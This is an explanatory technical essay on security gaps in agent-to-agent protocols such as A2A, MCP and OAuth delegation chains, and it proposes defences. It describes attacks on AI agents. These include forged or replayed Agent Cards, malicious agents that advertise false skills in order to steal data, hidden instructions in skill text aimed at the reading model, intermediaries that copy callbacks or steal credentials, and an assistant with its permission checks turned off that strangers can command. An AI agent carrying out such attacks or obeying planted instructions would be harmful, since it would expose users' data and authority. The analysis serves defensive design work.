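A2A recommends that clients verify at least one signature, because a card may carry several while a company replaces its keys. An attacker who alters a card can therefore leave the broken original signature in place and add a new one. If B accepts any valid signature, it will accept the altered card.

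Old A2A cards are a problem because they have no expiry date. If Tagus Travel moved its agent and let the old domain lapse, an attacker could buy that domain and circulate the old card with its original signature. The company can prevent this by retiring the key that signed the card, provided clients notice that the key has been retired.

### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds, the holder of some private key signed exactly this card, and nobody has altered it since. This follows from the mathematics alone, so it is also true of a card that an attacker wrote and signed. A valid signature doesn't prove that Tagus Travel published the card or that the agent can do what the card advertises, though it is easy to assume both.

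B can conclude that Tagus Travel published the card only if it knows that the key belongs to Tagus Travel. The A2A specification permits B to get the key from a trusted key store or from the address in the card, but does not define when the address is good enough. Lotfi and colleagues list this gap as one of their two findings about discovery and classify it as spoofing. In the Python library that Ghumare describes, the developer supplies the function that looks up keys, so the developer decides which source to trust.

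B could accept keys only from the domain it expects, tagus.example. It would then reject keys from the attacker's own address, as long as it learned the domain from somebody other than the attacker. *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, specification.website's guide for website owners, objects to signatures of this kind on catalogues of agents. Anyone who can rewrite the signed file on a web server can usually rewrite the key file on the same server, so the signature would not reveal the break-in. The site removed its own signature for this reason. It recommends keys that a break-in would not reach, such as a key the client stored earlier or one published in signed DNS records.

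The objection holds when B fetches the card directly from the company, because TLS already proves which domain sent it. It is weaker when the card comes through a registry. The registry can change its copy of the card but not the keys on tagus.example, so a signature tied to that domain still protects B from the registry's changes.

Nothing in the signature bears on whether the advertised skills are real. In A2A, a skill consists mainly of an identifier, a name, a description and some tags, all of which the publisher writes. Ghumare notes that A2A gives these fields no fixed meaning, so a client has to match tasks to agents with its own rules or by asking a language model. (The text can also contain instructions aimed at that model, a danger that belongs with agents that rewrite tasks.)

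Lotfi and colleagues describe how an attacker could use this without breaking any rule or triggering a protocol error. The attacker publishes a correctly signed card that advertises expertise in a field such as medical records. A client picks the agent based on this description, logs in and hands over confidential data. The agent keeps the data and returns invented results, which other agents may then use in their own work.

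### Would third-party attestation help?

As a remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party, an *attester*, sign a statement about a particular skill. The statement would tie together the skill, the agent's identity and signing key, and a period of validity, so that another agent could not copy it onto its own card. Before handing over a sensitive task, a client would have to find a valid statement and take the attester's keys from a list configured in advance, never from an address in the card. The same rules would apply to extended cards.

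This closes the gap in trusting attesters' keys, because a false card can no longer supply its own authority. The formal model confirms that a client following the rule will refuse an agent without a valid statement, but it cannot establish whether attesters will do their job well.

The attester's job looks difficult. An attester could run an agent through test bookings, but the operator can replace the underlying language model the next day or pass real tasks to a cheaper subcontractor. A2A agents are opaque, so neither the attester nor the client would necessarily notice. Short validity periods would reduce the risk but raise the cost, which would burden small publishers most. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the statement would not guarantee behaviour at run time.

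A skill attestation would help against invented results, since an agent that passed a serious test can probably do the work. It would not protect the client's data, because an agent that is good at reading medical records can also steal them. To protect the data, an attester would have to vouch for how the operator handles it, which is closer to a company audit than to a test of skill. Attestation still seems worth having for tasks where a wrong answer could do serious harm, mainly because it gives clients somebody to hold responsible.

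### Registries and names in late 2026

A2A doesn't define a standard registry, which Ghumare lists among the protocol's remaining gaps. The best-known attempt to fill this gap is Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a draft specification that Microsoft and Google announced in June 2026 with partners including Nvidia, Salesforce and Hugging Face. According to Microsoft's *Agentic Resource Discovery specification (ARD)*, GitHub simultaneously launched a finder that lets its Copilot assistant discover and call agents and tools while it works. With such a finder, an assistant can connect to an agent it found in a registry without a person having chosen that agent.

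Under ARD, each company lists its agents and tools in a catalogue file on its own domain. Registries collect the catalogues, and a client searches a registry in ordinary language. In *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026), every entry has a name built around the publisher's domain, such as `urn:ai:tagus.example:agent:booking`, and either contains the agent's card or links to it. The name stays the same if the company moves the agent to another server. An optional *trust manifest* holds a cryptographic identity and links to documents such as security audits. The identity must match the domain in the name.

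ARD's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* states that ARD "verifies nothing and vouches for no one". ARD carries claims, and registries and clients determine which ones to accept. Each search result has a relevance score from 0 to 100, which must not be used as a rating of trust or safety. However, a registry must check that a catalogue is hosted on the domain it claims or is cryptographically linked to that domain, so that nobody can list an agent under Google's name from an unrelated website.

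This domain check verifies little about people who publish on somebody else's platform. In one of the specification's examples, a solo developer's tool has a name built on hf.co, Hugging Face's domain. The check can confirm Hugging Face at most, and the platform has to vouch for the developer's account. The example also places the entry in a catalogue on GitHub Pages without a trust manifest, so a registry that applied the rule strictly would have to reject the entry.

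All this protects an honest registry against dishonest publishers. A dishonest registry is another matter, and it has several options:

- It can leave out Tagus Travel or rank a partner's agent above it. The client sees only the answer, so it cannot tell favouritism from a poor search.
- It can keep the entry and change the link to the card. The FAQ says that a signature on the trust manifest lets a client confirm that nobody altered the record. But as specification.website points out, the signature covers only the manifest, so a changed link leaves it valid.
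- It can remove the manifest. Since manifests are optional, the client has no way to know that there was one.
- It can refer the client to a second registry that it also controls, or merge that registry's results into its own.
- It can record who is looking for what, even if every answer is correct.

A client can detect a changed link by fetching the publisher's catalogue from the domain in the name and comparing the links. Bu and colleagues also expect the agent at the end of the link to prove the identity in its manifest, for example with a certificate, which would expose an impostor's server. Neither check helps against omission or ranking by a registry, and the only defence against those is to query several registries run by different organisations.

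In practice, clients have few catalogues or registries to query. API Evangelist, a site that monitors web interfaces, surveyed 43,834 domains and four live registries nine weeks after the ARD draft appeared. It found nine companies publishing a catalogue, none of which fully conformed to the draft. Only two of ARD's eleven corporate backers served one on their own domains. Every referral from one registry to another led to a second index run by the same operator. Nine weeks is early for any standard, so these figures are better evidence of what a client could rely on last summer than of ARD's prospects.

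Other projects try to make a registry's records harder to falsify. AGNTCY's *AI Catalog over Directory* (2026) places ARD on top of a directory that identifies each record by a value computed from its contents. A client that already has the right identifier can detect any change to the record, but it still has to get that identifier from somewhere. Courtney's *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* describes a trust layer anchored in domain names. The service gives an agent one certificate for its server and another for its versioned identity, and it records registrations in a public log that operators can add to but not rewrite. The log doesn't prevent a dishonest operator from registering a false agent, but the entry stays visible, so anyone who checks the log, including the company being impersonated, can find it afterwards.

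These schemes all establish who controls a name. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* points out that control of a domain does not prove legal authority, delegated permission or safe behaviour. In an example from the *Trust Index Open Specification* (2026), a payment agent has verified an invoicing agent's domain, certificate and log entry but still cannot determine whether to trust it with $50,000. The specification proposes a separate index to score agents on such questions, though a client would then have to decide whether to trust the index.

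### The tenant field

Even the right URL may not identify a single agent, because a gateway may use the tenant, the card's opaque routing string, to choose among several. This allows a form of shadowing that is particularly hard to notice. Suppose Tagus Travel rents space on a platform where all agents share one URL, and its tenant is `tagus-01`. An attacker who is also a customer there copies the card and changes the tenant to their own, `tagus-07`. The URL's domain is correct and the certificate is genuine, so a person who inspects the address will find nothing wrong. A signature from a key B trusts would reveal the change, because the canonical card includes the tenant.

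A card signature doesn't control what the gateway does with the string after it arrives. G can send a request for `tagus-01` to another agent, by mistake or on purpose. The task that comes back has an identifier, a status and results, but no field naming the agent that did the work. TLS has authenticated G, but B has to trust G for the rest unless C signs its own replies.

### Callback addresses

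A reply usually needs no address, because it returns over the connection the client opened. Some tasks take hours, though, and A2A lets a client register a *callback address*, or webhook, where the server sends updates. B might give C the address `https://b.example/updates` and a secret that C must include with each update. The updates can contain the whole task, including its results.

C, in turn, assumes that the callback address it received belongs to the client whose task it is working on. A2A recommends that servers reject callback addresses inside private networks, so that a client can't use C to reach machines behind its company's firewall. It doesn't require C to check who controls a public address. Lotfi and colleagues list unverified callback addresses among their eleven findings, as a threat to availability and confidentiality.

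A dishonest client can threaten availability by registering a stranger's address for thousands of tasks, and C will then send the stranger unwanted traffic. C must attempt each delivery at least once and may retry failed deliveries.

Intermediaries put confidentiality at risk. G can read B's registration and replace the address with its own. To avoid alerting B, G can instead add a second address, since a task may have several and C must try to deliver to all of them. B still receives its updates, while copies go to the second address. B can ask C for the list of registered addresses, but the answer also passes through G. Anyone else who obtains B's access token could add an address in the same way. The specification only recommends HTTPS for callbacks, so the copies might travel unencrypted.

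Any intermediary that handled the registration can also forge updates, because it has seen the secret that B must check in each notification. Ghumare advises using a separate secret for each registration, which limits the damage from a leak to one task.

A common remedy is a challenge, in which the server sends a random value to a new address and waits for the right response before using it. WebSub, a web standard for subscriptions, works this way. A challenge would protect strangers from unwanted traffic, because their servers would not answer correctly, but it would not stop G, which can answer at its own address. To stop G, C needs a way to check that the address is associated with B, such as a list of permitted callback domains that the operators of B and C agreed on beforehand over a channel G does not control.

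Callbacks also don't make it easy to bypass an agent in the middle of a chain. B could give C an address that belongs to A, so that C sends results directly to A, much as KQML's recruiting messages allowed. But C creates its own identifier for the task, and A2A requires a client to check that the identifier in a notification belongs to a task it expects. A would have to reject C's update unless B had already told A the identifier.

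B can treat each callback as only a hint that something has changed, then ask C for the current state of the task over a connection B opens itself. A forged notification then makes B send one unnecessary request. This does not stop copies from being sent to other addresses, so for confidential work B may do better to register no callback and ask C for updates at intervals.

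## How the original requester's identity is lost along a chain

A2A requires C to authenticate every request, but only one connection at a time. When the booking for Ana's trip arrives, C has checked the credential of the agent that connected to it, not Ana's, because her connection ended at A.

### Four meanings of "authenticated"

When an operator promises that its agent accepts only authenticated requests, the word can refer to four different parties:

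- The *immediate caller* holds the credential used on the receiver's own connection.
- The *software agent* is the particular program that wrote the message.
- The *operating organisation* runs that program and answers for what it does.
- The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the request is made, in this case Ana.

A credential identifies whatever the login server issued it for. If B's company uses one API key for all its agents, C can recognise the company but not the agent. AGNTCY's identity service avoids this by creating a separate login registration for each agent. Agent Cards don't reliably identify B to C either. A card can name the agent's provider, but the field is optional and the card's publisher fills it in. B's request to C also doesn't have to refer to B's card.

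The table shows what each receiver on Ana's trip can check. "On B's word" means that the receiver has only B's statement.

| | A receives m1 | B receives m2 | C receives m3 from B | C receives m3 through G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate caller | Ana, checked | A, checked | B, checked | G, checked |
| Software agent | None; Ana writes m1 | A, if it has its own credential | B, if it has its own credential | B, on G's word |
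| Operating organisation | None | A's operator, if the login records name it | B's operator, if the login records name it | B's operator, on G's word |
| Principal | Ana, checked | Ana, on A's word | Ana, on B's word | Ana, on B's word, as passed on by G |

G belongs to C's company, so C can reasonably rely on it. B is an outsider, and B wrote everything C has read about Ana, including her name and the price limit. C cannot check that A exists. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that the caller a server authenticates may be only a coordinator working for somebody else.

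A2A's designers deliberately kept identity out of the message body. *A2A Protocol Auth, Taken Apart*, by a developer who writes as kt, gives three reasons: anyone can put a false name in a message, gateways can already check credentials in headers, and a name in both places could lead to contradictions. These are good reasons for a single connection, but they don't help C identify the original requester when B acts for somebody else.

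Losing the requester's identity often does no harm. If B buys a room from C and pays for it, B is C's business customer, and C hardly needs to know who will sleep there. Ana's identity matters when permission depends on it, for example when B asks C to spend her loyalty points or cancel a booking she made earlier. C could identify her if she had logged in at C's own login server and let B carry the resulting token. But B chose C only after Ana made her request, so she had no reason to log in there in advance.

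### How an authorisation request loses its origin

Suppose C can get a lower price by using Ana's points in another company's loyalty programme, but has no access to her account. A2A provides for this with *in-task authorisation*. C moves its task to a state called "authorisation required" and must attach a message explaining what it needs, unless the two sides have settled the details in some other way.

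The finding that Lotfi and colleagues call multi-hop identity loss arises when such a request travels back along a chain. In their scenario an attacker controls B, and every message follows the specification. On Ana's trip it would go like this:

1. Ana logs in to A and asks for the trip, so A knows who she is.
2. A passes the task to B and logs in with its own credential. B can no longer check Ana's identity.
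3. B passes the booking to C, again with its own credential.
4. C finds that it needs access to the loyalty account, pauses its task and sends B an explanation.
5. B is working on a task for A, so it pauses that task as well and sends A an explanation.
6. A shows the request to Ana.
7. Ana goes to the loyalty programme and obtains a credential for whichever agent needs it.

At step 6, the request appears to come from A. Ana would see the same thing if A were requesting the points for itself, or if there were ten more agents between A and C. A can't show her more, because B's message has no field for the agent that started the request, the person it concerns or the number of hops.

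A2A itself supplies little information about a paused task. AGNTCY's sample of one contains a task identifier, a conversation identifier, the state, a time and a one-sentence notice that restarting a payments service requires approval. It doesn't identify the agent that is trying to restart the service.

The identifiers don't help Ana trace the request either. *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, a guide from the integration software vendor MuleSoft, explains that each broker (MuleSoft's term for a coordinating agent) generates its own conversation and task identifiers for the requests it receives. The identifiers A gets from B therefore differ from those B got from C, and only B can match them up.

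Lotfi and colleagues point out that the loyalty programme has to decide whether to grant access without learning from A2A who started the chain or which agent will use the credential. They also note that if the credential travels back through B, B can keep a copy and use it later for something else. An attacker who controls one popular intermediate agent could collect credentials this way from many chains.

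In the researchers' TLA+ model of this finding, A2A's existing protections failed to prevent the violation, but a signed record of the originator and the delegation chain removed it. The model doesn't show how often anyone could exploit the gap in practice.

### Does A2A already prevent this?

To limit the damage, A2A requires agents to arrange to receive credentials outside its messages unless the parties have agreed otherwise, since every agent in the chain could read a credential sent in a message. If the parties do send credentials in messages, A2A recommends that each credential work only for the agent that asked for it. If the credential contains sensitive information, only that agent should be able to read it.

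The current draft of the specification, which AGNTCY quotes, also forbids agents to treat reaching the "authorisation required" state as permission for any operation, or to assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages on the same task. If Ana lets C use her points for the room, C can't take that as approval for an upgrade the next day, unless the credential's issuer, the agent's implementation or an extension provides for it.

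Lotfi and colleagues argue that the rules for protecting credentials depend on information the protocol doesn't supply. To send a credential directly to the agent that asked for it, or to make it work only for that agent, somebody has to know which agent that is. A2A lets A reply to the paused task with questions, so A could ask B who wants the points, but A would again have to rely on B's word.

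The separate channel has a similar weakness. Ana needs an address to visit, and if it comes with the explanation, it has passed through B. B could replace C's link with one that requests access for B. An ordinary login page offers some protection because it usually displays the name under which the requesting program registered, so Ana would see B's name instead of C's. But she has probably never heard of either company, so she may well approve.

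The study's argument therefore seems strongest on how well Ana can decide, since A2A's rules don't ensure that she knows who is asking. The credential is easiest to steal when it travels in messages, and considerably harder to steal when the loyalty programme gives it directly to a program it has registered.

Some products do put credentials in messages. MuleSoft documents a gateway policy that checks the body of an A2A message for a second access token and pauses the task if it finds none. Over a single hop, the token reaches only the gateway, which is supposed to have it. If the caller got the token from an agent earlier in the chain, that agent and any others that passed it along also had access to it.

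To fix this, Lotfi and colleagues want every authorisation request to carry the signed record from their model, for example in a token obtained through token exchange. They also want credentials that work only with the right agent's key. *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Profile for OAuth Transaction Tokens* (Liu and Yuan, 2025) instead proposed putting the A2A call chain into a type of token meant for internal services, but the draft has expired. *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (DSR Corporation, 2026) proposes signed statements from third parties, which an agent could present to prove its qualifications.

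A record of the chain would show Ana that C, an agent she did not choose, is requesting her points, but she would still have to judge whether the request makes sense. AGNTCY argues that the approver needs to see the requested action next to her original objective. In its example, an engineer asks an agent to find out why a shop's checkout has become slow and to fix it if that is safe. A specialist agent further down the chain then asks to restart the payments service. The engineer can judge this request because she knows what the restart is for. A server can't do so automatically because the objective is free text, which gives it nothing precise to compare the restart with.

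### The confused deputy

An honest B can also cause harm. A *confused deputy* is a program that has its own authority and mistakenly lets someone without that authority benefit from it. The term dates from 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could record statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to that file, which it was, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

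Hardy considers whether the compiler should have checked the file name, but finds no good rule for it to apply. Customers had legitimate reasons to name files in other directories, perhaps even in the compiler's own, and a list of forbidden names would need an update with every new sensitive file. He traces the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. It wrote statistics with Tymshare's permission and was supposed to write debugging output with the customer's, but it had no way to specify which permission it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

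Hardy's solution is the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. The customer in the story had no capability for the billing file, so he could not have made the compiler overwrite it.

B is in much the same position as the compiler. It serves many assistants besides A. Suppose its business account with C lets it cancel any booking it has made. Another client mistypes a booking number and asks B to cancel 4471, which is Ana's. B sends the cancellation with its own credential, and C confirms that B may cancel the booking and cancels it. Nobody has lied, and C has followed its own rules, but C can't tell a cancellation requested by Ana from one requested by a stranger, because both arrive as requests from B.

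B could prevent this by checking that the client cancelling is the one that booked. That works as long as each of B's clients acts for one person. If A uses one credential for thousands of people, B can establish that the request came from A but not that it came from Ana, so B wouldn't detect a mix-up inside A.

Free text makes the check harder. As AGNTCY points out, an A2A request doesn't name the skill it invokes, so the receiving agent has to infer the skill from the message. B may have to decide from a sentence such as "sort out the Lisbon booking" both what the client wants and whose permission it needs.

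The possible harm depends on how much authority the deputy has. kt gives the example of an adapter that turns the programming assistant Claude Code into an A2A server. The assistant normally needs permission settings before it will use tools, but the operator can turn that requirement off. Any task that arrives over A2A can then make the assistant edit files and run commands with the operator's authority. If the operator hasn't restricted who may call the server, a stranger can send such a task without stealing a credential.

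### When knowing an identifier is enough

Knowing a conversation's identifier shouldn't be enough to join it, but in A2A, an intruder who has an account with B and knows the identifier of A's conversation can do so. Lotfi and colleagues call this *cross-client context injection*. It relies on an intentional feature of the specification, which lets a client start a new task within an existing conversation by sending only the conversation identifier.

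A2A requires B to reject a message whose task belongs to a different conversation, but the intruder's message doesn't specify a task, so the rule doesn't apply. The intruder could then ask for a summary and learn Ana's dates and budget, or skew B's next offer by writing that the customer now prefers a particular hotel.

It is debatable whether the specification permits this. Lotfi and colleagues read section 13.1, on access to data, as protecting only tasks. Its wording is slightly broader. It covers operations that access or list "tasks and other resources" and requires an authorisation check on every request. A careful developer could count a conversation among those resources. But the detailed rules mention only task operations, and each agent defines its own access boundaries, so a developer could still claim that a server complies even if it never checks who owns a conversation. The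 specification would be safer if it explicitly covered conversations.

#### Who sees the identifiers

A and B both know the identifier of their conversation, and so does any gateway or broker that can read the messages between them. C normally doesn't, because B's conversation with C has its own identifier. C does learn it if B reuses it when contacting C, which A2A makes possible by letting a server accept an identifier that the client supplies.

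Encrypting the message body may not hide the conversation identifier. EMQX's *08 multi turn conversation*, part of a design for sending A2A messages over MQTT, lets developers copy the identifier into a message property, which the broker can read even when it can't read the body.

Callbacks spread identifiers further. The specification's sample notification contains both the task identifier and the conversation identifier, so anyone who receives a copy learns both. Monitoring services may also hold them, because Ghumare advises developers to label tracing records with both. This advice is sensible for finding faults and harmless if the server checks who is asking.

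#### The same problem in MCP

MCP's July 2026 revision moved long-running jobs into an extension called Tasks. A client starts a job, receives a task identifier and later uses it to fetch the result. According to *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), an analysis by the security company Mindgard, the extension's text doesn't require the server to check whether the caller is entitled to the task. On a server that does only what the text requires, anyone with the identifier can read the result, receive updates, respond to the job's requests for input or cancel it.

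The proposal behind the extension did contain such a requirement. Mindgard found that the published text repeats three of the proposal's four security points word for word but omits the one about checking permission. The project's test suite had listed that requirement as impossible to test from outside, but it had also listed the requirement for hard-to-guess identifiers as untestable, and the published text kept that one. Mindgard concludes that somebody probably dropped the sentence by accident, and it has reported the difference to the maintainers.

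MCP's general rule on checking access tokens doesn't fill the gap, because a server could follow it and still give any logged-in caller access to any task. Some servers have no logins. According to the proposal, such a server may have nothing to tie a task to, in which case the task's identifier is the only protection.

A long random identifier is hard to guess but easy to copy. Mindgard notes that such identifiers end up in log files, support tickets and error reports, and may now also appear in a language model's context. The extension also doesn't make a task expire when the login that created it expires. A task identifier used this way resembles Hardy's capability, because it both names the task and grants access to it. In Hardy's design, however, programs didn't refer to files by text names, so there was no string to copy.

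#### The ownership rule

For A2A, Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record which authenticated client created each conversation. The server must reject messages from anyone else, without using the conversation's history, unless the owner has given them access.

Developers can build such checks today. kabir (2026), a contributor to A2A's Java library, proposed an optional component that records who owns each task and checks every attempt to read or change it. Ghumare adds that a server should give the same answer for a task that doesn't exist and a task the caller isn't allowed to see. Otherwise an attacker can learn which identifiers are real by trying them.

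The rule protects conversations only between callers that the server can tell apart. On Ana's trip, B would record A as the owner, because A is the client that logged in. Another company's agent could no longer enter the conversation, but B couldn't stop A from mixing up Ana's conversation with another user's. If a gateway in front of B replaced every caller's credential with its own, B would record the gateway as the owner of every conversation, and the rule would no longer keep the gateway's clients out of each other's conversations.

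## Passing on limited authority to the next agent

A can let B act for Ana by handing over the access token it received when she logged in. This is simple but dangerous, because a bearer token lets B do everything Ana allowed A to do. If the token covers her email and calendar as well as her bookings, B can read those too. The services can't distinguish B's requests from A's, because both agents send the same token. If B then gives the token to C, C gains the same powers.

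### Why MCP forbids servers to pass tokens on

The Model Context Protocol authorization rules forbid *token passthrough*: "MCP servers MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens," meaning tokens that aren't valid for the server's own resources. A server that needs another company's service must get a separate token from that service's login server.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons why a server shouldn't pass a client's token to the service behind it. A server may limit how often clients call it, check their requests or monitor traffic. If a client's token also works at the service behind the server, the client can call that service directly and avoid these controls. Logs also become unreliable. The server may be unable to read a token that another company issued, so it can't tell its clients apart, and the service behind it may record the requests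 under the wrong identity. Finally, if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use it at the others.

The document also advises developers to keep tokens separate from the start in servers that only relay requests, because such servers may need their own controls later.

### Restricting a token to one recipient

RFC 8707, an internet standard, lets a client specify where it intends to use a token. The client puts the recipient's address in the `resource` parameter, and the login server writes the recipient into the token's audience field, `aud`. Other services should then reject the token. MCP clients must send this parameter even to login servers that don't support it, where it has no effect.

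An audience restriction stops B from using a token meant for B at Ana's loyalty programme, but it doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen token at the service it was issued for. The restriction is only as precise as the address it names. Model Context Protocol recommends the most specific address available, because several servers can share a domain, and a token for the whole domain might work at all of them.

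The restriction also means A can't forward its own token, because C would reject it. B needs a new token valid at C.

### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), published as RFC 8693, describes how a program can trade one token for another. B can send its login server a *subject token* that represents Ana and an *actor token* that represents B. B also specifies the service it wants to call and the permissions it needs. If the login server approves the request, it issues a new token.

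If B sends only the subject token, the new token identifies only Ana, and C can't see that B is involved. The standard calls this *impersonation*. If B sends both tokens, the login server's policy determines whether the new token identifies Ana as the subject and B as the party acting for her, which is *delegation*.

Token exchange can replace a broad token with one that only allows bookings at C. But RFC 8693 doesn't require the new token to be narrower, so this too depends on the login server. A careless request can also produce a broad token. If B asks for permission to read and cancel at both a hotel and an airline, it is asking for all four combinations, even if it only needs to read at one and cancel at the other.

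The old token stays valid after the exchange unless its type or the login server's rules prevent that. The two tokens aren't linked afterward, so if Ana withdraws her permission, the new token may keep working until it expires. Jones warns that if a login server doesn't authenticate the programs that request exchanges, anyone who steals one token can trade it for others.

### Binding a token to its holder's key

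A login server can make a stolen token useless by tying it to a private key that the thief doesn't have. The server puts a fingerprint of the holder's public key or certificate in the token, and the holder must prove it has the private key whenever it uses the token.

With mutual TLS (RFC 8705), B proves this when it opens the connection. If there is a gateway G between B and C, B's connection ends at G, so C never sees B's certificate and has to rely on what G reports.

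With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449), B signs a short proof for every request. The proof contains the request's address and method, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. B sends the proof in a header, so C can check it even when G delivers the request, as long as C knows the public address B used.

Either method stops somebody who finds the token in a log file from using it. Neither restrains B, which has the key. DPoP also doesn't cover the body of the request, so G could still change the order on its way to C. (Preventing that requires a signature over the message's content.)

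Another limit is that most deployed access tokens are still bearer tokens, which aren't bound to a key, as Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*. A binding can also be lost during an exchange. *Standardize act Across Assertion Grants and JWT Access Tokens* points out that if the login server omits the key's fingerprint from the new token, the receiving service can't enforce the binding.

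### Tokens the holder can narrow

Token exchange requires a visit to the login server at every step. *Macaroons*, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, let a holder narrow a token without contacting anybody. The issuer starts with an identifier and a secret key k, and computes a keyed checksum using a standard function called HMAC. Each new restriction gets its own checksum, with the previous checksum as the key:

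s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only create bookings")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "at most €600")

Suppose the issuer gives A the identifier and s₀. A adds both restrictions and sends B the identifier, the restrictions and s₂, but not the earlier checksums. B can add a third restriction in the same way, but it can't remove the €600 limit, because that would require s₁, which B can't compute from s₂. The service that receives the macaroon uses k to repeat the calculation, then checks that the request meets every restriction.

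The service therefore needs the secret key, which it usually has because it issued the macaroon. If Ana has no account with C, A has no macaroon from C to narrow. *Biscuit*, a newer design, uses public-key signatures, so any service with the issuer's public key can check a token, though it must still decide whether to trust the issuer. Macaroons and Biscuits are bearer tokens unless a restriction requires a particular key, and A can pass either on without narrowing it.

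In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue for putting an agent's limits in signed credentials, because a mistake in the policy software that checks each call can silently widen the agent's permissions. In their design, an agent's authority passes through four stages, from its developer to the running program, and each stage can only narrow it. This would limit the damage from a policy mistake at a later stage, but not from an overly broad grant at the first. *InterSAGE* is a position paper that leaves detailed proofs and performance tests to later publications.

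### The token that C receives

For now, suppose that everyone on Ana's trip uses the same login server, login.example. Three tokens then carry her authority:

1. Ana logs in, and her phone sends A a token with Ana as the subject and A as the audience.
2. A exchanges it for a token with B as the audience and A as the current actor, and sends that to B.
3. B exchanges the second token for a third, with C as the audience and B as the current actor.

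Decoded, the third token could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "ana@login.example",
  "aud": "https://agents.tagus.example/a2a",
  "iat": 1777629600,
  "exp": 1777629900,
  "scope": "bookings.create",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-Bs-public-key" },
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://b.example",
    "act": { "sub": "https://a.example" }
  }
}
```

The issuer is in `iss`, the subject in `sub` and the audience in `aud`. The token is valid for five minutes, between the two times given in seconds since 1970. It can be used only to create bookings, and `cnf` ties it to B's key. The outer `act` field identifies B as the current actor, and the inner one identifies A as an earlier actor. The login server signs the whole token.

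C checks the signature, the audience, the expiry time, the permission and B's proof that it holds the key. If these checks pass, C has the login server's confirmation that B is acting for Ana, which is much stronger evidence than B's claim alone.

### What earlier actors prove

C must ignore A's entry in the token when deciding whether to accept the booking, because RFC 8693 requires C to consider only the top-level fields and the current actor. "Prior actors identified by any nested act claims are informational only," Jones writes. C therefore can't use A's entry to enforce a rule such as "accept bookings only if Ana's own assistant started the chain". An operator that wants such a rule needs the login server to enforce it before issuing the token, or some other evidence.

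The rule makes sense because nobody signs the individual steps, and the login server copies the history from the token it receives. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up from February 2026, describes how an attacker could exploit this without breaking into the login server. Suppose B also has a credential belonging to another agent, D. B sends the login server Ana's token from A, but with D's credential as the actor token. Both tokens are valid, and RFC 8693 doesn't require the server to check that they belong to the same task. The server may then sign a token that omits B and lists D as the current actor and A as the earlier one.

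The write-up rates the problem as critical where systems use the chain for access decisions or audits. That seems too severe for access decisions. If B stole D's credential, it could already pretend to be D elsewhere, and if D gave it to B willingly, D really is taking part. The rating is more convincing for audits, because an investigator would blame D and overlook B.

RFC 8693 offers a partial remedy with a token field called `may_act`, which identifies who may act for the subject next. If A's token for B listed only B there, and the login server enforced the field, the server would refuse D. But the field is optional, and it doesn't establish that the actor's credential belongs to this task. The write-up also proposes a signed receipt for each step.

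Two drafts are meant to make chains more useful. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to record a chain, which differ in how much of it a recipient sees. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for actors across several kinds of token. For now, C can use the earlier actors listed in the chain to investigate a problem, but not to prove who handled the request.

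### What happens if B misuses the token

If B sends the same booking twice within five minutes, C will find the token valid both times. The fresh identifier in each DPoP proof doesn't prevent this, because B can sign another proof. C has to recognise the duplicate itself, for example by accepting each token or booking reference only once. After five minutes, B can ask for a new token if the one from A is still valid, so the lifetime of C's token doesn't determine how long B can act for Ana.

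If B sends the token to Ana's loyalty programme instead, the programme should reject it because the audience is C. But B can ask the login server for another token with the programme as the audience. Whether B gets it depends on the login server's policy, which should take into account what Ana allowed. The audience field therefore works well against a thief who has only this token, but less well against B, which can request others.

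Finally, B might order a €900 trip. The token permits bookings without mentioning a price, so C accepts the order. A token could include Ana's €600 limit by using Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), an OAuth standard for more detailed permissions, and C could then refuse the order. But if the login server got the limit from B, B could have supplied a higher one. The limit has to be set before B receives anything, and the login server must refuse to raise it. Even then, B could make two bookings of €600, or buy a flight elsewhere for €400 and a hotel from C for €600. C can't enforce a limit on the total if it doesn't see every purchase.

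C could also ask for Ana's approval. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes an early draft for this, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge. C would reject B's order and return a signed description of it. B would pass the description back along the chain, and a login server would get approval from Ana or another responsible person, then issue a token for exactly that order. This is better than letting an agent ask Ana in its own words, because B couldn't change €900 to €600 in the description without breaking the signature. However, the login server must know which key belongs to C. Otherwise, B could write and sign a description itself.

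### IETF work on longer chains

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is working on several of these problems. DeCock cites one count of more than 70 drafts proposed by individuals to its OAuth group alone. Anyone can submit a draft, so most are proposals rather than agreed plans.

The group has adopted *transaction tokens*, which protect a request inside one organisation. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a short-lived signed token that records who started a transaction and its fixed details. Its example is an order to buy 100 shares of Microsoft. Each internal program passes on the token unchanged, so a compromised program can't change the order to 1,000 shares without invalidating the signature.

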